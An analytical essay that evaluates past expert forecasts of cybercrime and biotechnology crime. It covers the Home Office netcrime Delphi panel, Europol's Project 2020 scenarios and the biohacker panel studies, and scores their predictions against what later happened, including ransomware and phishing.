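Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) also describes a shift in attackers' methods, from locking victims' data to threatening to publish it. Good backups let a company recover locked data, but they don't stop attackers from publishing it. Europol counted more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025, although it calls fraud the fastest-growing area of organised crime.

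Both panels identified a crime that grew, but it is hard to say which panel was closer to the truth. Fraud has far more victims among the public, while a single ransomware attack can shut down a hospital or factory. Coutorie's panels compared two kinds of crime without a common measure, such as the number of victims or the money lost.

Many crimes also fit both descriptions. Morris gives the example of hackers who steal passwords to get further into a network, copy the card details in its database and then use the cards to buy goods, so the computer is first the target and later the tool. Of the 4.5 million frauds in the British survey, 2.8 million involved bank and credit accounts, and such frauds usually depend on someone obtaining or using the victim's account details. Europol's *Organised Crime Online* (2025) describes data as a means of attack, a target and a by-product. According to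 the legal journal eucrim, Europol's 2025 assessment of cybercrime also found that criminals both sell stolen data and use it to commit further crimes.

Both panels were predicting kinds of crime that were already known in 1995. Britain had passed its Computer Misuse Act, which covered hacking and virus writing, in 1990. An early form of ransomware had appeared in 1989, when thousands of people received a floppy disk that disabled their computers and demanded payment to an address in Panama. The panels were really forecasting which kind of crime would matter more, and those forecasts are nearly impossible to score because the two kinds overlap.

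### What each panel's plan would have left out

A prevention plan based only on the police panel's view would probably have concentrated on recognising fraud, tracing payments and training detectives to use computer evidence. It would have been less help to a hospital whose records an attacker had locked. The hospital would have needed backups the attacker couldn't reach, prompt fixes for software flaws, and a network divided so that one infected computer couldn't infect the rest.

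The hackers' view would have led to better protection for computers and data, but that does little against a fraudster who persuades a victim to send money willingly, as in a romance scam. A bank can help by delaying an unusual payment or warning the customer, and the police by finding the people who collect the money.

These would have been gaps in emphasis, since neither panel claimed that the other kind of crime would disappear. But a police force with money for only one new unit would have had to choose. Morris's example suggests that it should look for links between the two crimes. If a shop notices that its customers' card details have been stolen and tells the banks, they can cancel the cards before anyone uses them. Neither better network security nor more fraud detectives would arrange for shops to alert banks.

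### Security professionals and biohackers

*The Future of Biotechnology Crime* (Elgabry, Nesbeth and Johnson, 2022) used the same design to study how criminals might misuse biotechnology. One panel consisted of traditional experts, including professionals in national security and intelligence. The other included "biohackers", who experiment with biotechnology in unexpected ways, often outside universities and companies. The study had three rounds. Elgabry reported in written evidence to a UK parliamentary committee in 2021 that it ran from April 2019 to May 2020 and looked five years ahead.

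Both panels strongly agreed that offenders would attack the computer systems behind hospitals and medical devices, through data breaches and corporate espionage. They also agreed on the remedies, including more public education about biosecurity and more money for it. The non-traditional panel produced more scenarios, and its members' views varied more.

The main prediction described something that was already happening. *Cyber-biological convergence*, a review of research on the subject, mentions an Indiana hospital that paid hackers $55,000 in 2018. The WannaCry ransomware had disrupted hospitals across England the year before. Elgabry's own evidence includes security flaws that researchers had disclosed in insulin pumps in 2011 and in a pacemaker in 2013. *A Systematic Review of the Criminogenic Potential of Synthetic Biology* (2020), by the same three researchers, had identified 15 articles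 from 2013 to 2019 on biotechnology that criminals could exploit. Some panellists had probably read about these dangers before their interviews.

The attacks on healthcare continued. FinCEN counted 389 ransomware incidents in the American healthcare industry from 2022 to 2024, with payments of about $305 million. Only financial services paid more. But anyone who assumed in 2019 that the attacks of 2018 would continue would also have been right. The prediction about medical devices is harder to check, because FinCEN's figures don't show whether any of the attacks involved one. The prediction about corporate espionage is even harder to check, because a company may never discover that someone has copied its data.

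Elgabry told the committee in April 2021 that the study had "proved an effective 'red teaming' exercise to forecast biocrime trends". Four of the five forecast years were still to come, so nobody could know yet how good the forecasts were. The study also wasn't red-teaming in the usual sense, because the participants described possible attacks without trying any.

In a follow-up study in *BAKE*, Elgabry, Nesbeth and colleagues (2025) asked four groups about pills that contain sensors and send data from the patient's gut. They asked about possible crimes, security, regulation and what patients should know, and reported how many ideas each kind of participant produced. The first group had also designed such pills in a hackathon, a short design competition.

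| Group | People | Suggestions | Suggestions per person | Suggestions with consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackathon participants, mostly students | 9 | 119 | 13 | 24 |
| Traditional experts | 5 | 81 | 16 | 12 |
| Biohackers | 3 | 91 | 30 | 31 |
| Patients | 6 | 78 | 13 | 19 |

The three biohackers produced nearly twice as many suggestions per person as the five traditional experts. Part of that difference may arise because the researchers reported unique suggestions, and people in a larger group are more likely to repeat one another. On possible crimes alone, the biohackers made 18 suggestions and the traditional experts made 20.

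The table also complicates the earlier finding that biohackers' views vary more. Consensus meant that more than 70% of a group chose "strongly agree", so all three biohackers had to choose it. They still reached consensus on more suggestions than any other group. All three were American men whom the researchers had found through the same online community, which may explain why they agreed so often.

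The biohackers agreed that criminals would steal data from the pills. One participant based this on existing crime, saying, "Currently we see at least a few high profile data breaches each year". The group strongly rejected the idea that offenders could use the pills to scam people. Like Coutorie's hackers, they more readily saw the technology as a target than as a tool for fraud, though this was one answer from three people about one product.

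In the third round, everyone could change their ratings after seeing a summary of their group's answers, but nobody did. The study therefore lacked the benefit that Delphi panels can get from feedback. Elgabry and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show their method produces more, or more useful, information than other methods.

### Checking what a hacker knows

A study's organisers can check a police officer's career with the officer's employer, but a hacker who has broken the law has good reason to hide the details. The Home Office considered recruiting hackers for the study that Morris wrote up but dropped the idea, partly because their experience and competence would have been too difficult to check.

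A criminal record is poor evidence of skill, because it shows only that someone broke the law and got caught, perhaps years ago and with methods that no longer work. If a hacker has no record, the organiser has to rely on the hacker's own stories, which may be exaggerated. For the 2025 study, Elgabry and colleagues chose biohackers who were recognised within the community, including through media coverage of their work. Other biohackers are probably better judges of skill than an outside researcher, but media coverage may favour people who are good at publicity. Traditional experts needed at least one year of relevant training or experience, which is easy to check but a low standard.

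Practical tests would give better evidence. An organiser could ask candidates to find a known flaw in a practice system, or could give them the start of several closed cases and ask what the offenders did next. The first test measures technical skill. The second, a form of seed question, comes closer to measuring whether someone understands how criminals behave. A person could do well on one test and badly on the other.

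The biohackers in the biotechnology studies are not necessarily offenders. Elgabry defines them by their technical experience of biotechnology, with or without formal qualifications. They may know how a device could fail without knowing who would buy stolen data or whether a simpler crime would pay better. Coutorie's panel included people who had broken the law, but skill at breaking into computers doesn't prove that someone can predict what other criminals will do.

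### Whether varied ideas make better forecasts

A second panel is most valuable when it predicts real threats that the first one missed, because a longer list also brings more false alarms. Suppose twelve new kinds of fraud appear, and police and hackers had each predicted six of them. Together they predicted ten of the twelve if only two frauds were on both lists, but just six if both panels named the same ones.

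Organisers can lose this advantage by keeping only the ideas that participants agree on. In the last round of the 2025 study, 45 people rated security measures gathered from all four groups. Five measures passed the 70% threshold, including encryption, up-to-date software on the device and strong passwords. These are sensible precautions for almost any connected device, and an organiser could list them without consulting biohackers. An unusual idea may fail such a vote because most participants don't know enough to judge it.

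When experts give numbers instead of lists, the effect of variety follows from an identity:

(average estimate − truth)² = average of (estimate − truth)² − variance of the estimates

The variance measures how far the estimates lie from their average. More varied estimates therefore produce a better average if the individual errors stay the same size. But people whose estimates vary more may also make larger errors. Suppose 100 hospitals will pay a ransom next year, and the police expect 60 while the hackers expect 130. Their average is 95, which is closer than either estimate. If the police expect 130 and the hackers 200, the estimates are just as far apart, but the average is 165, which is less accurate than the police estimate alone. Variety helps most when the groups err in opposite directions, and an organiser can't know in advance whether they will without testing them.

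Separate panels at least show when the groups disagree. If Coutorie's nine police had rated the danger of attacks on stored data at 3 out of 10 and the seven hackers had rated it at 8, the average for all sixteen people would have been 5.2, which was neither group's opinion. With fourteen police and two hackers, the same two ratings would have averaged 3.6.

*Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback* (Brookes, Macefield and colleagues, 2016) tested what happens when two groups do see each other's answers. Patients and health professionals rated which outcomes surgical trials should measure, or which facts surgeons should discuss with patients. Between rounds, half of the participants saw only their own group's ratings, and the other half saw both groups' ratings, shown separately. Depending on the trial, patients and professionals agreed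 on 65% to 82% of the items to keep among those who saw only their own group's ratings, and on 74% to 94% among those who saw both.

These questions had no correct answers, so the trials can't show whether the participants' answers became more accurate or only more similar. They do suggest that the timing of feedback matters. If police and hackers see each other's ratings from the start, some of their disagreement may disappear before anyone has examined it. An organiser could instead record each panel's first answers separately, then have the panels exchange ratings and reasons. If the hackers change their forecast after the police explain how fraudsters collect their money, the organiser can see both the original disagreement and why the hackers changed their minds.

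## The British Home Office panel on internet crime, 2002 to 2003

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, put all its experts on a single panel. Between October 2002 and February 2003, it asked them which crimes to expect on the internet and computer networks in two to five years' time. Sheridan Morris, a Home Office researcher, led the exercise, and the ministry published the results in December 2004. The results are easier to check than most crime forecasts because Morris printed an average rating for every threat on the panel's list.

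### Who was on the panel

The organisers invited 73 people, of whom 53 agreed to take part and 48 answered the first questionnaire. The largest group, 17 people, worked in computer security, for example at telephone companies, internet providers and consultancies. Eight came from law enforcement, seven from universities, six from fraud work, three each from government, anti-piracy work and child protection, and two from technology companies. These figures add up to 49, one more than the 48 who answered.

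The organisers left out hackers and people who traded pirated software because they worried about confidentiality and the difficulty of checking their competence. They also looked for professional futurologists but found nobody suitable. As a result, most panellists prevented, investigated or studied crime for a living.

The panel's forecasts stayed close to current events. While the survey was running, some threats that had looked new in the first round appeared in technical journals, and some offences reached the courts. Morris named the study *The future of netcrime now* for this reason, and thought this focus on the present was natural for experts who dealt with such problems every day. Some forecasts that seem to have come true therefore describe crimes that had already begun.

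### Two rounds but only one set of ratings

The first questionnaire asked the experts open questions about which threats they expected, what form each would take, and why. The panel sent back about 2,500 comments, which Morris and two colleagues merged into 425 items. These were 101 criminal threats, 187 proposed responses and 137 "technology challenges", meaning technologies that criminals could misuse, such as file sharing. If ten people had called for more police training, for example, their comments would have become one item. Merging kept the list manageable but hid how many experts had thought of each item independently.

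In the second round, the experts received three questionnaires that listed the items with some of the reasons behind them, and they rated and commented on each item. Of the original 48 experts, 38 completed the questionnaire on criminal threats, 29 the one on technology and 28 the one on responses.

The experts could not revise their ratings after reading one another's comments, so the exercise left out the step that seems to give a Delphi panel its advantage over a simple average.

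In the Belgian police pilot of 2006 and 2007, the organisers did try to make experts respond to one another, but the number of outside experts fell from 14 to three. Loyens and colleagues report that only one outside expert met the first deadline. The organisers sent reminders, extended the deadline and interviewed those who still had not answered. In the second round they disregarded late replies, which probably explains much of the fall.

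The Belgian organisers had started in August, hoping people would have more time in the summer, but many experts had other priorities. Academics were especially hard to recruit, perhaps because anonymous work earned them no publication or credit. The answers ranged from two lines to long texts that an expert's colleagues had helped to write. Some experts may also have misunderstood the second round because the instructions did not make its purpose clear. Nine outside experts came to the closing workshops, which offered a chance to meet people.

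The Home Office kept more of its panel, probably because choosing a number from 1 to 5 takes less effort than responding to a 50-page summary. The Belgian police considered their pilot a success, but Loyens and colleagues describe only the method, not the forecasts, so readers cannot check whether any came true.

### Ratings that barely differed

The Home Office panel rated how significant each threat would be in three to five years, compared with the time of the survey. The possible ratings were 1 (highly significant), 2 (significant), 3 (no change), 4 (less significant) and 5 (insignificant). For the criminal threats, 55% of the ratings were 1 or 2, 40% were 3, and 5% were 4 or 5.

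The averages were therefore close together, as they were in a much later Delphi study of 272 experts on AI. Of the 101 criminal threats, 77 had an average between 2.00 and 2.60, and only one, the theft of computer components, averaged above 3. If opinions on a single threat varied as much as the ratings did overall, an average from 26 people would have a margin of error of about 0.3. The top threat, the online grooming of children, averaged 1.88, which is hard to distinguish from the 2.18 of a threat ranked about thirtieth.

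This is partly because the organisers listed only threats that at least one panellist had named, and added no implausible ones for comparison. The experts could also call as many threats significant as they liked. They didn't have to weigh the threats against each other, as they would have if each expert had been given 100 points to divide among them.

The scale also mixed how serious a threat is with whether it is growing. An expert who thought a crime was already widespread and would remain so could reasonably answer either 1 ("significant") or 3 ("no change"). The panel gave 2.70 to "419" fraud, in which a stranger promises the victim a share of a fortune and then asks for a fee. This well-established fraud therefore ranked 95th out of 101, perhaps because some experts meant that it would stay as common as it was.

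Wording made a large difference too. Four items covered intruders who get into a company's data through its wireless network:

| How the item described the threat | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Stealing card details, with wireless interception as one method | 2.33 |
| Espionage by tapping data, particularly on wireless networks | 2.45 |
| Breaking into a wireless network from nearby | 2.95 |
| Intercepting traffic on a wireless network | 3.17 |

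Someone who read only the first row would think wireless security deserved attention, but the last row alone would suggest that the danger was, if anything, receding. The items are not identical, though, and fewer people rated the last two.

The most extreme averages often came from few people, because experts could decline to rate a threat they knew little about. Only 13 people rated the misuse of forged identity documents in immigration, which scored 1.62, and only nine rated harassment by video conference, which scored 3.22. An average of nine answers varies more by chance than an average of 30, so items that few people rate are more likely to land at the top or bottom of a ranking.

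Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. Morris gives 1.88 as the lowest rating for any criminal threat, but a table of fraud threats includes one from the technology questionnaire rated 1.71. The stated average for the technology items, 1.65, must be wrong, since only two of the 137 scored below that. Political spies score 2.24 in one table and 2.29 in another, which moves them about six places because the ratings are so close together.

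Morris described the ratings as only a "notional indicator" of priorities and said that no item stood out. Pinsent Masons' *On-line paedophiles top net-crime threats, says report*, a news item from a law firm, nevertheless named online child abuse as the top threat, although corporate spies were rated only 0.01 below the leading item. Seven of the ten highest-rated threats did concern child abuse, but Morris wondered whether heavy media coverage of the subject had influenced the panel.

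### Ten threats and what happened to them

Morris gives the forecast horizon as two to five years in some places and three to five in others. Either way, it ended by February 2008, five years after the survey closed. The table shows ten threats and separates what had happened by then from what happened later. The wireless threat comes from the technology list, and the other nine come from the list of criminal threats or Morris's discussion of them.

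| Threat | Average rating | By February 2008 | After the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate spies | 1.89 | Cases known, extent unknown | Still hard to measure |
| Identity theft against online government services | 2.05 | Hit | Continued |
| Software that steals passwords | 2.07 | Hit | Grew further |
| Malicious software on mobile devices | 2.08 | Mostly a false alarm | Common on smartphones |
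| Money laundering with electronic cash | 2.19 | Partial hit | Much larger, with cryptocurrency |
| Stolen card details used online | 2.33 | Hit, but already under way | Continued |
| Extortion by denial of service | 2.34 | Hit, sooner than the horizon | Continued |
| Fake web pages that capture card details | 2.44 | Hit | Continued |
| Extortion by data corruption | 2.69 | Minor | A leading crime, as ransomware |
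| Interception of wireless traffic | 3.17 | Hit, despite the low rating | Continued |

The panel's best forecast was that offenders would use stolen identities to defraud online government systems for VAT, income tax and tax credits, which are payments to families and people on low incomes. A new tax credit scheme began in April 2003, two months after the survey closed. By the end of 2005, fraudsters had used stolen identities to make £55 million of false claims through its website, according to the National Audit Office's *HM Revenue and Customs 2005-06 Accounts*. The tax authority closed the site on 2 December 2005. The full audit by the National Audit Office (2006) mentions investigations into 41 organised fraud cases, most of which involved several claims with stolen identities.

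This prediction was specific, and it came true within three years. The Home Office published it a year before the site closed, but that did not prevent the crime. In the companion volume on responses, Morris suggested that the government give registered users of its online services basic security measures, such as virus protection. Those measures would not have stopped this fraud, because the stolen details came from a government department's payroll, not from users' computers. Public Finance's *Huge level of tax credits fraud likely* (2005) reported that the criminals had obtained the National Insurance numbers of up to 13,000 civil servants.

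The panel was also right about fake websites. Before the survey's results appeared, criminals were already sending emails that led customers to copies of their bank's website, a fraud called phishing. Recorded incidents in Britain rose from 312 in the first half of 2005 to 5,059 in the first half of 2006, according to The Register (2006), though better detection explained part of the increase. According to a UK Parliament briefing, phishing had affected almost all of the country's high street banks.

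The panel rated fake card pages 2.44, which put them in the lower half of the list of criminal threats. But in the technology questionnaire, a broader item about bogus websites scored 1.79 and ranked among the top ten. Someone who read only the first questionnaire would have underestimated the problem.

Losses from online banking fraud give a less tidy picture than the number of incidents:

| Year | Losses from online banking fraud in Britain |
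|---|---|
| 2004 | £12 million |
| 2005 | £23 million |
| 2006 | £33.5 million |
| 2007 | £22.6 million |
| 2008 (almost all after the horizon) | £52.5 million |

The first two figures come from iTnews' *Web banking fraud losses double in U.K*, the next two from Martin (2008), *Online banking call to arms*, and the last from IT Pro's *Online banking fraud rises by 132 per cent*. Losses fell in the last full year of the forecast period and more than doubled the year after. Someone who checked the forecast in early 2008 might have concluded that the banks were getting fraud under control. Martin also reports that phishing incidents in the first quarter of 2008 were up 200% on a year earlier, so the number of attempts was a poor guide to the money lost.

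The panel's prediction about password-stealing software was a more modest success. IT Pro reports that as online shopping and banking became popular, criminals increasingly used programs that record what a person types. The panel rated malicious software that copies passwords a greater concern (2.07) than recording programs on shared computers, such as those in libraries and internet cafés (2.62). That ranking was right, since people mostly bank and shop on their own devices.

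Fraud with stolen card details was well established when the panel met, so the useful question was how fast it would grow. British losses from fraudulent purchases by internet, phone or post reached £328.4 million in 2008, 13% more than the year before, according to Electronic Payments International. That implies about £290 million for 2007, which was within the panel's forecast period, compared with the £151 million that iTnews gives for 2004. These purchases accounted for 54% of all card fraud in 2008. Morris had warned that new chip and PIN cards would not reduce this kind of fraud, because they protect only purchases made with the physical card, and the figures are consistent with that warning.

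Silicon UK reports that losses of this type rose 243% between 2001 and 2008, while the value of transactions rose 524%. If both figures cover the same purchases, the loss per pound spent fell by about 45% even though total losses grew. The panel's "significant threat" could refer to either measure.

Extortion by denial of service appeared before the period the panel had been asked to forecast. Offenders use many hijacked computers to flood a website with requests until it stops working, then demand money to leave it alone. According to Pinsent Masons' *Russian hackers arrested over bookie blackmail*, attacks on British online bookmakers began in October 2003, eight months after the survey closed. The bookmakers were good targets because an attack just before a big sporting event would shut down their websites during their busiest hours.

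SC Media reports that three men made more than 50 such attacks in 30 countries. They extorted over £2 million and cost companies £40 million, and a Russian court sentenced each of them to eight years in prison. The panel had ranked this threat 51st out of 101, which gave British bookmakers little reason to prepare. Predicting it did not require much foresight, because the panel knew of earlier examples, including attacks that disrupted Amazon, eBay and Yahoo in February 2000.

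Wireless interception is the clearest case of a misleadingly low rating. Only two of the 137 technology items were rated lower. From 2005, thieves got into the network of TJX, the American retailer that owns TK Maxx, through weakly protected wireless connections at its shops and took the details of more than 45 million payment cards.

### Three forecasts that are harder to judge

The panel ranked corporate spies as the second-highest threat, a judgment that is almost impossible to check. In 2005, Israeli police uncovered a group of private investigators who had planted spying software on companies' computers for business rivals, and police in London arrested the man who wrote it. But such cases cannot show that corporate spies were a greater danger than disaffected employees, whom the panel rated 2.47. A House of Lords committee concluded in August 2007, according to beSpacific, that "no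 accurate data exist" on the incidence and cost of online crime.

The panel worried that electronic cash would let criminals move money without leaving a paper trail. Some members had in mind "virtual purses" on mobile phones, which people in parts of Asia were already using at vending machines. The closest match during the forecast period was e-gold, an online currency backed by gold. In April 2007, American prosecutors charged the company behind it with conspiracy to launder money, and it pleaded guilty the following year. Bitcoin appeared in January 2009, after the forecast period had ended. It also differs from what the panel described because it keeps a public record of every payment, though without names.

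Malicious software for mobile phones existed by 2004, when a program called Cabir spread between handsets over short-range radio. It did little except drain the battery, and such programs caused little crime before 2008. Some panel members had identified a possible reason in advance, arguing that viruses would become a serious problem once most phones ran the same software. That happened as smartphones spread, after the forecast period had ended, so the panel was wrong about the timing.

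With so few scorable items, any measure of how well the panel's ratings separated the hits from the misses is rough. Six of the ten threats were clear hits by February 2008, and their average rating was about 2.4. The two that had come to little, mobile malware and extortion by data corruption, also averaged about 2.4. Without the wireless item, the average for the hits improves to 2.25, which would mean the ratings separated the two groups slightly.

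Five of the six hits came from the 101 criminal threats. The top 20 included two of those five, identity theft against government services and password-stealing software. Picking 20 threats at random would have included one of the five on average. The ranking was therefore a little better than chance on these items, though a different choice of items could easily change the result.

### Why the panel rated extortion low

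The panel ranked extortion by data corruption, in which an offender threatens to damage a company's data unless it pays, 94th out of 101. It scored 2.69, compared with an average of 2.34 for all criminal threats, and lower scores meant greater danger. Ransomware is its closest modern equivalent. The threat to steal information, which resembles the newer practice of threatening to publish a victim's files, came 98th. The panel rated none of the eight extortion threats as more dangerous than average.

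The panel was roughly right up to its own deadline. By 2006, criminals were using programs such as Gpcode to encrypt people's files and demand payment, but this remained a minor crime. The large payments that American banks have reported to the Treasury came years later. Officials seem to have still agreed with the panel after the deadline. The contents page of a later Home Office cyber crime strategy has headings for fraud, identity theft, data security and intellectual property theft, but none for extortion.

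The rating would have misled anyone who used it to plan beyond 2008, because the conditions for the crime were changing. Ransomware grew once criminals could combine strong encryption, access to company networks and a way to collect large payments from strangers. The panel had considered all three separately. It rated strong encryption 1.69, one of its highest scores, as a way for criminals to hide their messages, and it treated electronic cash as a way to launder money they already had. No item on the list combined the two to lock a victim's files and collect a ransom.

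Morris saw the general problem and advised future forecasters to consider new technologies together, since file sharing and fast home internet connections had reinforced each other in spreading pirated music. This is hard to do with a questionnaire. The 137 technology items alone form 9,316 possible pairs, far more than any panel could rate, and ransomware needed at least three ingredients, not just two. Participants in a scenario workshop can instead start with an offender who wants money and ask which technologies, used together, would make the crime profitable.

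## Europol's scenarios for cybercrime in 2020

About ten years after the Home Office survey, Europol, the European Union's police agency, tried a method that considers technologies in combination. In July 2012, it announced that it would lead Project 2020, a study of how cybercrime might change over the next eight years (Europol, 2012). The study was for the International Cyber Security Protection Alliance (ICSPA), whose members included companies and professional groups. Victoria Baines, then Europol's strategic adviser on cybercrime, led the work, and the security company Trend Micro was a partner.

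### From threat reports to three stories

Trend Micro first summarised what internet security companies were reporting in 2012. This baseline had 22 entries, such as attacks on online banking, politically motivated hacking and "crime as a service", in which criminals sell tools and services to one another. Threat analysts, lawyers and other specialists at Europol then read scientific abstracts and public material on new technologies, and the International Cyber Security Protection Alliance (ICSPA) held two workshops. The participants named in ABI Research's *Project 2020* (2013) include the City of London Police, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and experts from associations of prosecutors and security professionals.

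The team next mapped how technologies, laws and institutions depended on one another, and looked for openings that criminals could use. From these it wrote three linked stories and sent a draft to a review panel from governments, international organisations, industry and universities. The white paper, ICSPA's *Project 2020*, came out in September 2013. It contains no probabilities, ranking of threats or count of participants.

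The first story follows Kinuko, a 23-year-old who sees information through augmented-reality contact lenses and pays a company to manage her six online identities. The second is about Xinesys, a maker of household robots with just under 200 employees, and Lakoocha, a large communications company. The third describes South Sylvania, a fictional middle-income country that has automated its voting, its taxes and part of its policing. Kinuko's small business makes the wheels for Xinesys's robots, so readers can see how trouble at one supplier might reach a larger company. According to its *Future Imperfect*, Trend Micro also turned the stories into a web series of nine five-minute episodes.

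### Technology that came late

The team was right that companies would move their computing to the cloud, that people would bank and pay by phone, and that household devices would go online. It expected lenses like Kinuko's too early. Google had stopped selling its smart glasses to consumers by 2015, as Dawson notes in *Prediction*, and no comparable product had replaced the smartphone by 2020. Banks did not build the separate internet for secure payments that Xinesys uses, and no International Cybercriminal Court opened.

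ICSPA acknowledged that some of the technology might seem ambitious for 2020, but defended including it partly on the grounds that technology had outpaced expectations for half a century. ITPro's *2020 vision* gives home 3D printers, drone deliveries and driverless cars as counterexamples, all of which seemed likely to miss the 2020 deadline.

These delays affect the crime forecasts, because a crime that needs a new technology can't become common before the technology does. Its probability is

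P(crime) = P(technology spreads) × P(criminals misuse it, if it spreads)

The scenario team thought hard about whether fraudsters would exploit augmented-reality glasses if they became common, but assumed that they would be common by 2020. Few people owned the glasses, so the forecast that fraudsters would misuse augmented reality is still untested. If the glasses had, say, a 10% chance of becoming common by 2020, and fraudsters had a 90% chance of exploiting them in that case, the chance of widespread fraud through them was 9%.

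### Ten crimes checked against 2020

The white paper lists 17 criminal activities that might become more apparent by 2020, and the stories contain others. The table shows ten that are specific enough to check. The best starting point for the state of crime in 2020 is *Project 2030*, the follow-up study by Baines and Trend Micro's Rik Ferguson, which lists the threats that Europol, ENISA and Interpol reported that year.

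| Crime in the white paper | In 2012 | By 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals sell tools and services to each other | Common | Hit |
| Criminals hijack other people's processing power | Common | Hit, often to generate cryptocurrency |
| Hackers attack power supplies | Industrial systems already a target | Hit, in Ukraine in 2015 |
| Thieves steal millions of units of a virtual currency | Smaller thefts | Hit, for example at the Coincheck exchange in 2018 |
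| Offenders misuse drones | Rare | Hit, for example smuggling into prisons |
| Networks of hijacked machines move to the cloud | Early cases | Mostly wrong, as many used cameras and routers |
| Activists attack data centres | Not in the baseline | Near miss, as opponents of 5G burned phone masts |
| Attackers injure people through medical implants | Researchers had shown the flaws | No known criminal case |
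| Criminals fake body features such as irises to pass security checks | Researchers had shown it was possible | Rare, as criminals took over phone numbers instead |
| Fraudsters exploit augmented reality | Not in the baseline | False alarm |

Five of the ten were clear hits, and four of those continued or expanded something criminals were already doing in 2012. The team did much worse at predicting new kinds of crime. ICSPA said that the vast majority of the threats already existed to some degree. Half of the 22 baseline entries from 2012 reappear in the 2020 list under the same or nearly the same name, so a forecaster who had just copied the baseline would also have had many hits.

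Some predictions were only partly right. In the South Sylvania story, thieves steal millions of "Ochips", a planned global currency with government support. No such currency existed by 2020, but thieves stole about $530 million in privately issued tokens from Coincheck, a Japanese exchange.

Medical harm also came about in an unexpected way. Europol had mentioned hacked medical devices when it launched the project, before most of the research, according to Dark Reading's *Europol to lead International Cyber Security Protection Alliance consultation*. But the case that drew attention in 2020 involved ransomware that disabled a hospital in Düsseldorf, not a hacked implant. An ambulance had to take a patient elsewhere, and she died. German prosecutors opened a homicide investigation but later concluded that they couldn't prove the attack had caused her death.

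### The missing crimes

By 2020 Europol considered ransomware the top cyber threat facing the police, according to Infosec Institute. The white paper doesn't mention ransomware. Its seven categories of threats include break-ins for money and the destruction of data, but not extortion.

Ransomware was already publicly known at the time. In February 2013, Europol and the Spanish police announced the arrest of members of a gang whose software locked people's computers and displayed a fake police fine. CryptoLocker, which encrypted victims' files and accepted payment in bitcoin, appeared in the same month as the white paper.

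The stories also omit email payment fraud, in which someone poses as a supplier or senior manager and persuades an employee to send money. Xinesys has to watch for bogus companies and for criminals who manipulate its staff, but these criminals want goods, personal data and designs. In 2020, Americans reported losing about $1.8 billion to email payment fraud, more than to any other internet crime in the FBI's annual count. The fraud required only a believable email and a bank account to receive the money, not new technology.

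The scenarios partly anticipated cryptocurrency crime. The team foresaw large thefts and listed attacks on digital currency among the trends of 2012, but like the Home Office panel, it didn't foresee that offenders would use such currencies to collect payment for other crimes.

The Europol team studied technologies in combination, as Morris had advised, but still missed ransomware and email fraud, probably because it started with what new technology could do rather than with what an offender who wants money would do.

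A second team made the same mistake. Merrill and Weber (2025), in *Cybersecurity futures 2025*, reviewed four scenarios that their centre at the University of California, Berkeley, had helped to write in 2018. The scenarios left out the growth of ransomware, even though WannaCry had struck hospitals the year before. Merrill and Weber call this an "unacceptable miss" and say it happened because they had focused on technology instead of "economic organization and incentives". Ransomware groups had begun to let other criminals use their software, so an attacker no longer needed to be able to write it. Workshop participants could have identified this arrangement by asking how ransomware gangs might divide the work and the profits, without predicting any technical advance.

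Merrill and Weber judge themselves less strictly on attacks through a company's suppliers, which they class as something they "couldn't have seen", citing the SolarWinds attack that came to light in 2020. But attackers had spread the NotPetya malware through an update to Ukrainian accounting software in 2017, a year before the Berkeley team wrote its scenarios.

### What the authors counted as success

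Baines and her colleagues reviewed Project 2020 when its deadline arrived and found that 84% of the cybercrimes they had anticipated had appeared. This figure comes from *Uncertainty is no excuse for failing to prepare*, the industry group M3AAWG's account of a talk Baines gave in 2022.

The account doesn't give the number of crimes they counted or how common a crime had to be to count. They can't have used the list of 17 activities alone, because 14 hits out of 17 would be 82% and 15 would be 88%. More importantly, a high percentage is easy to reach when most of the threats already exist. A team that listed 20 existing crimes and five new ones would score 84% (21 out of 25) if all the existing crimes continued and only one of the new ones appeared.

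The percentage also leaves out crimes the team didn't name, so missing ransomware could not lower the score. A fairer review would report old and new crimes separately, list the major crimes the team missed, and use judges who hadn't written the stories.

### Gene Stephens's forecast for 2025

The American criminologist Gene Stephens wrote his forecast, "Cybercrime in the Year 2025", alone, without a baseline study or a review panel. It appears in *Future Challenges of Cybercrime*, edited by Finnie, Petee and Jarvis (2010), a volume from a working group of police futurists and the FBI.

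Stephens began by assessing his own earlier forecasts. In 1981 he had written that police computers would identify the most likely suspects and sometimes the exact offender, which he now called "overly optimistic". In 1995 he had correctly predicted more phone fraud, credit card theft and online stalking. He had also expected people to have computers in their brains by the early 21st century, and offenders to hack them. He defended that forecast by pointing out that it was still early in the century, much as Tetlock's experts had blamed the timing for their failed forecasts.

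For the years up to 2025, Stephens correctly expected identity theft to grow, scams to become more inventive, and people to do most of their business and socialising online. He also imagined blackmailers threatening to erase memories through tiny robots in the brain, and air full of invisible devices that record everything people do. He thought the concept of the internet and cybercrime might be "passé" by 2025.

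Part of the problem was arithmetic. Stephens relied on the inventor Ray Kurzweil's claim that the 21st century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2001. He gave a quarter of this, 5,000 years, to the first quarter of the century. But Kurzweil expected progress to accelerate, which would put most of it near the end. If the rate doubled every ten years, the first 25 years would contain

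(2^2.5 − 1) / (2^10 − 1) ≈ 0.46%

of the century's progress. That is about 90 years' worth, so even a reader who accepted Kurzweil's claim should have expected far less by 2025.

Project 2020 was more realistic about technology than Stephens was. Its most fanciful gadgets extended products that companies were already developing, and a review panel would probably have questioned the idea of robots in the brain. But Stephens had a harder task, because he was looking about 15 years ahead, roughly twice as far as the Europol team.

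The structured exercise had no such clear advantage in predicting crime. Stephens and the Europol team were both right mainly about crimes that already existed, and both missed payment fraud by email. Stephens came closer to predicting ransomware. He warned that as banks, hospitals and energy companies joined larger networks, a shutdown could leave customers at the mercy of extortionists. But he pictured the collapse of a worldwide network instead of thousands of separate attacks. One essay and one project with different deadlines aren't enough to show which method is better. A fair comparison would need several teams and several lone forecasters to answer the same questions about the same year.

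### What changed for Project 2030

Baines and Ferguson repeated the exercise in 2020 and 2021 with more outside checks. They drew their baseline from three international organisations as well as nine security companies, and added patents to the material they searched for new technology. They also surveyed specialists in security, law and international relations. Each of the survey's 32 multiple-choice questions gave a statement about 2030, such as "We will print our own food at home", which respondents could call too ambitious, about right or not ambitious enough. They received 101 completed surveys and adjusted their draft stories to fit the answers. They also polled security managers at an online conference.

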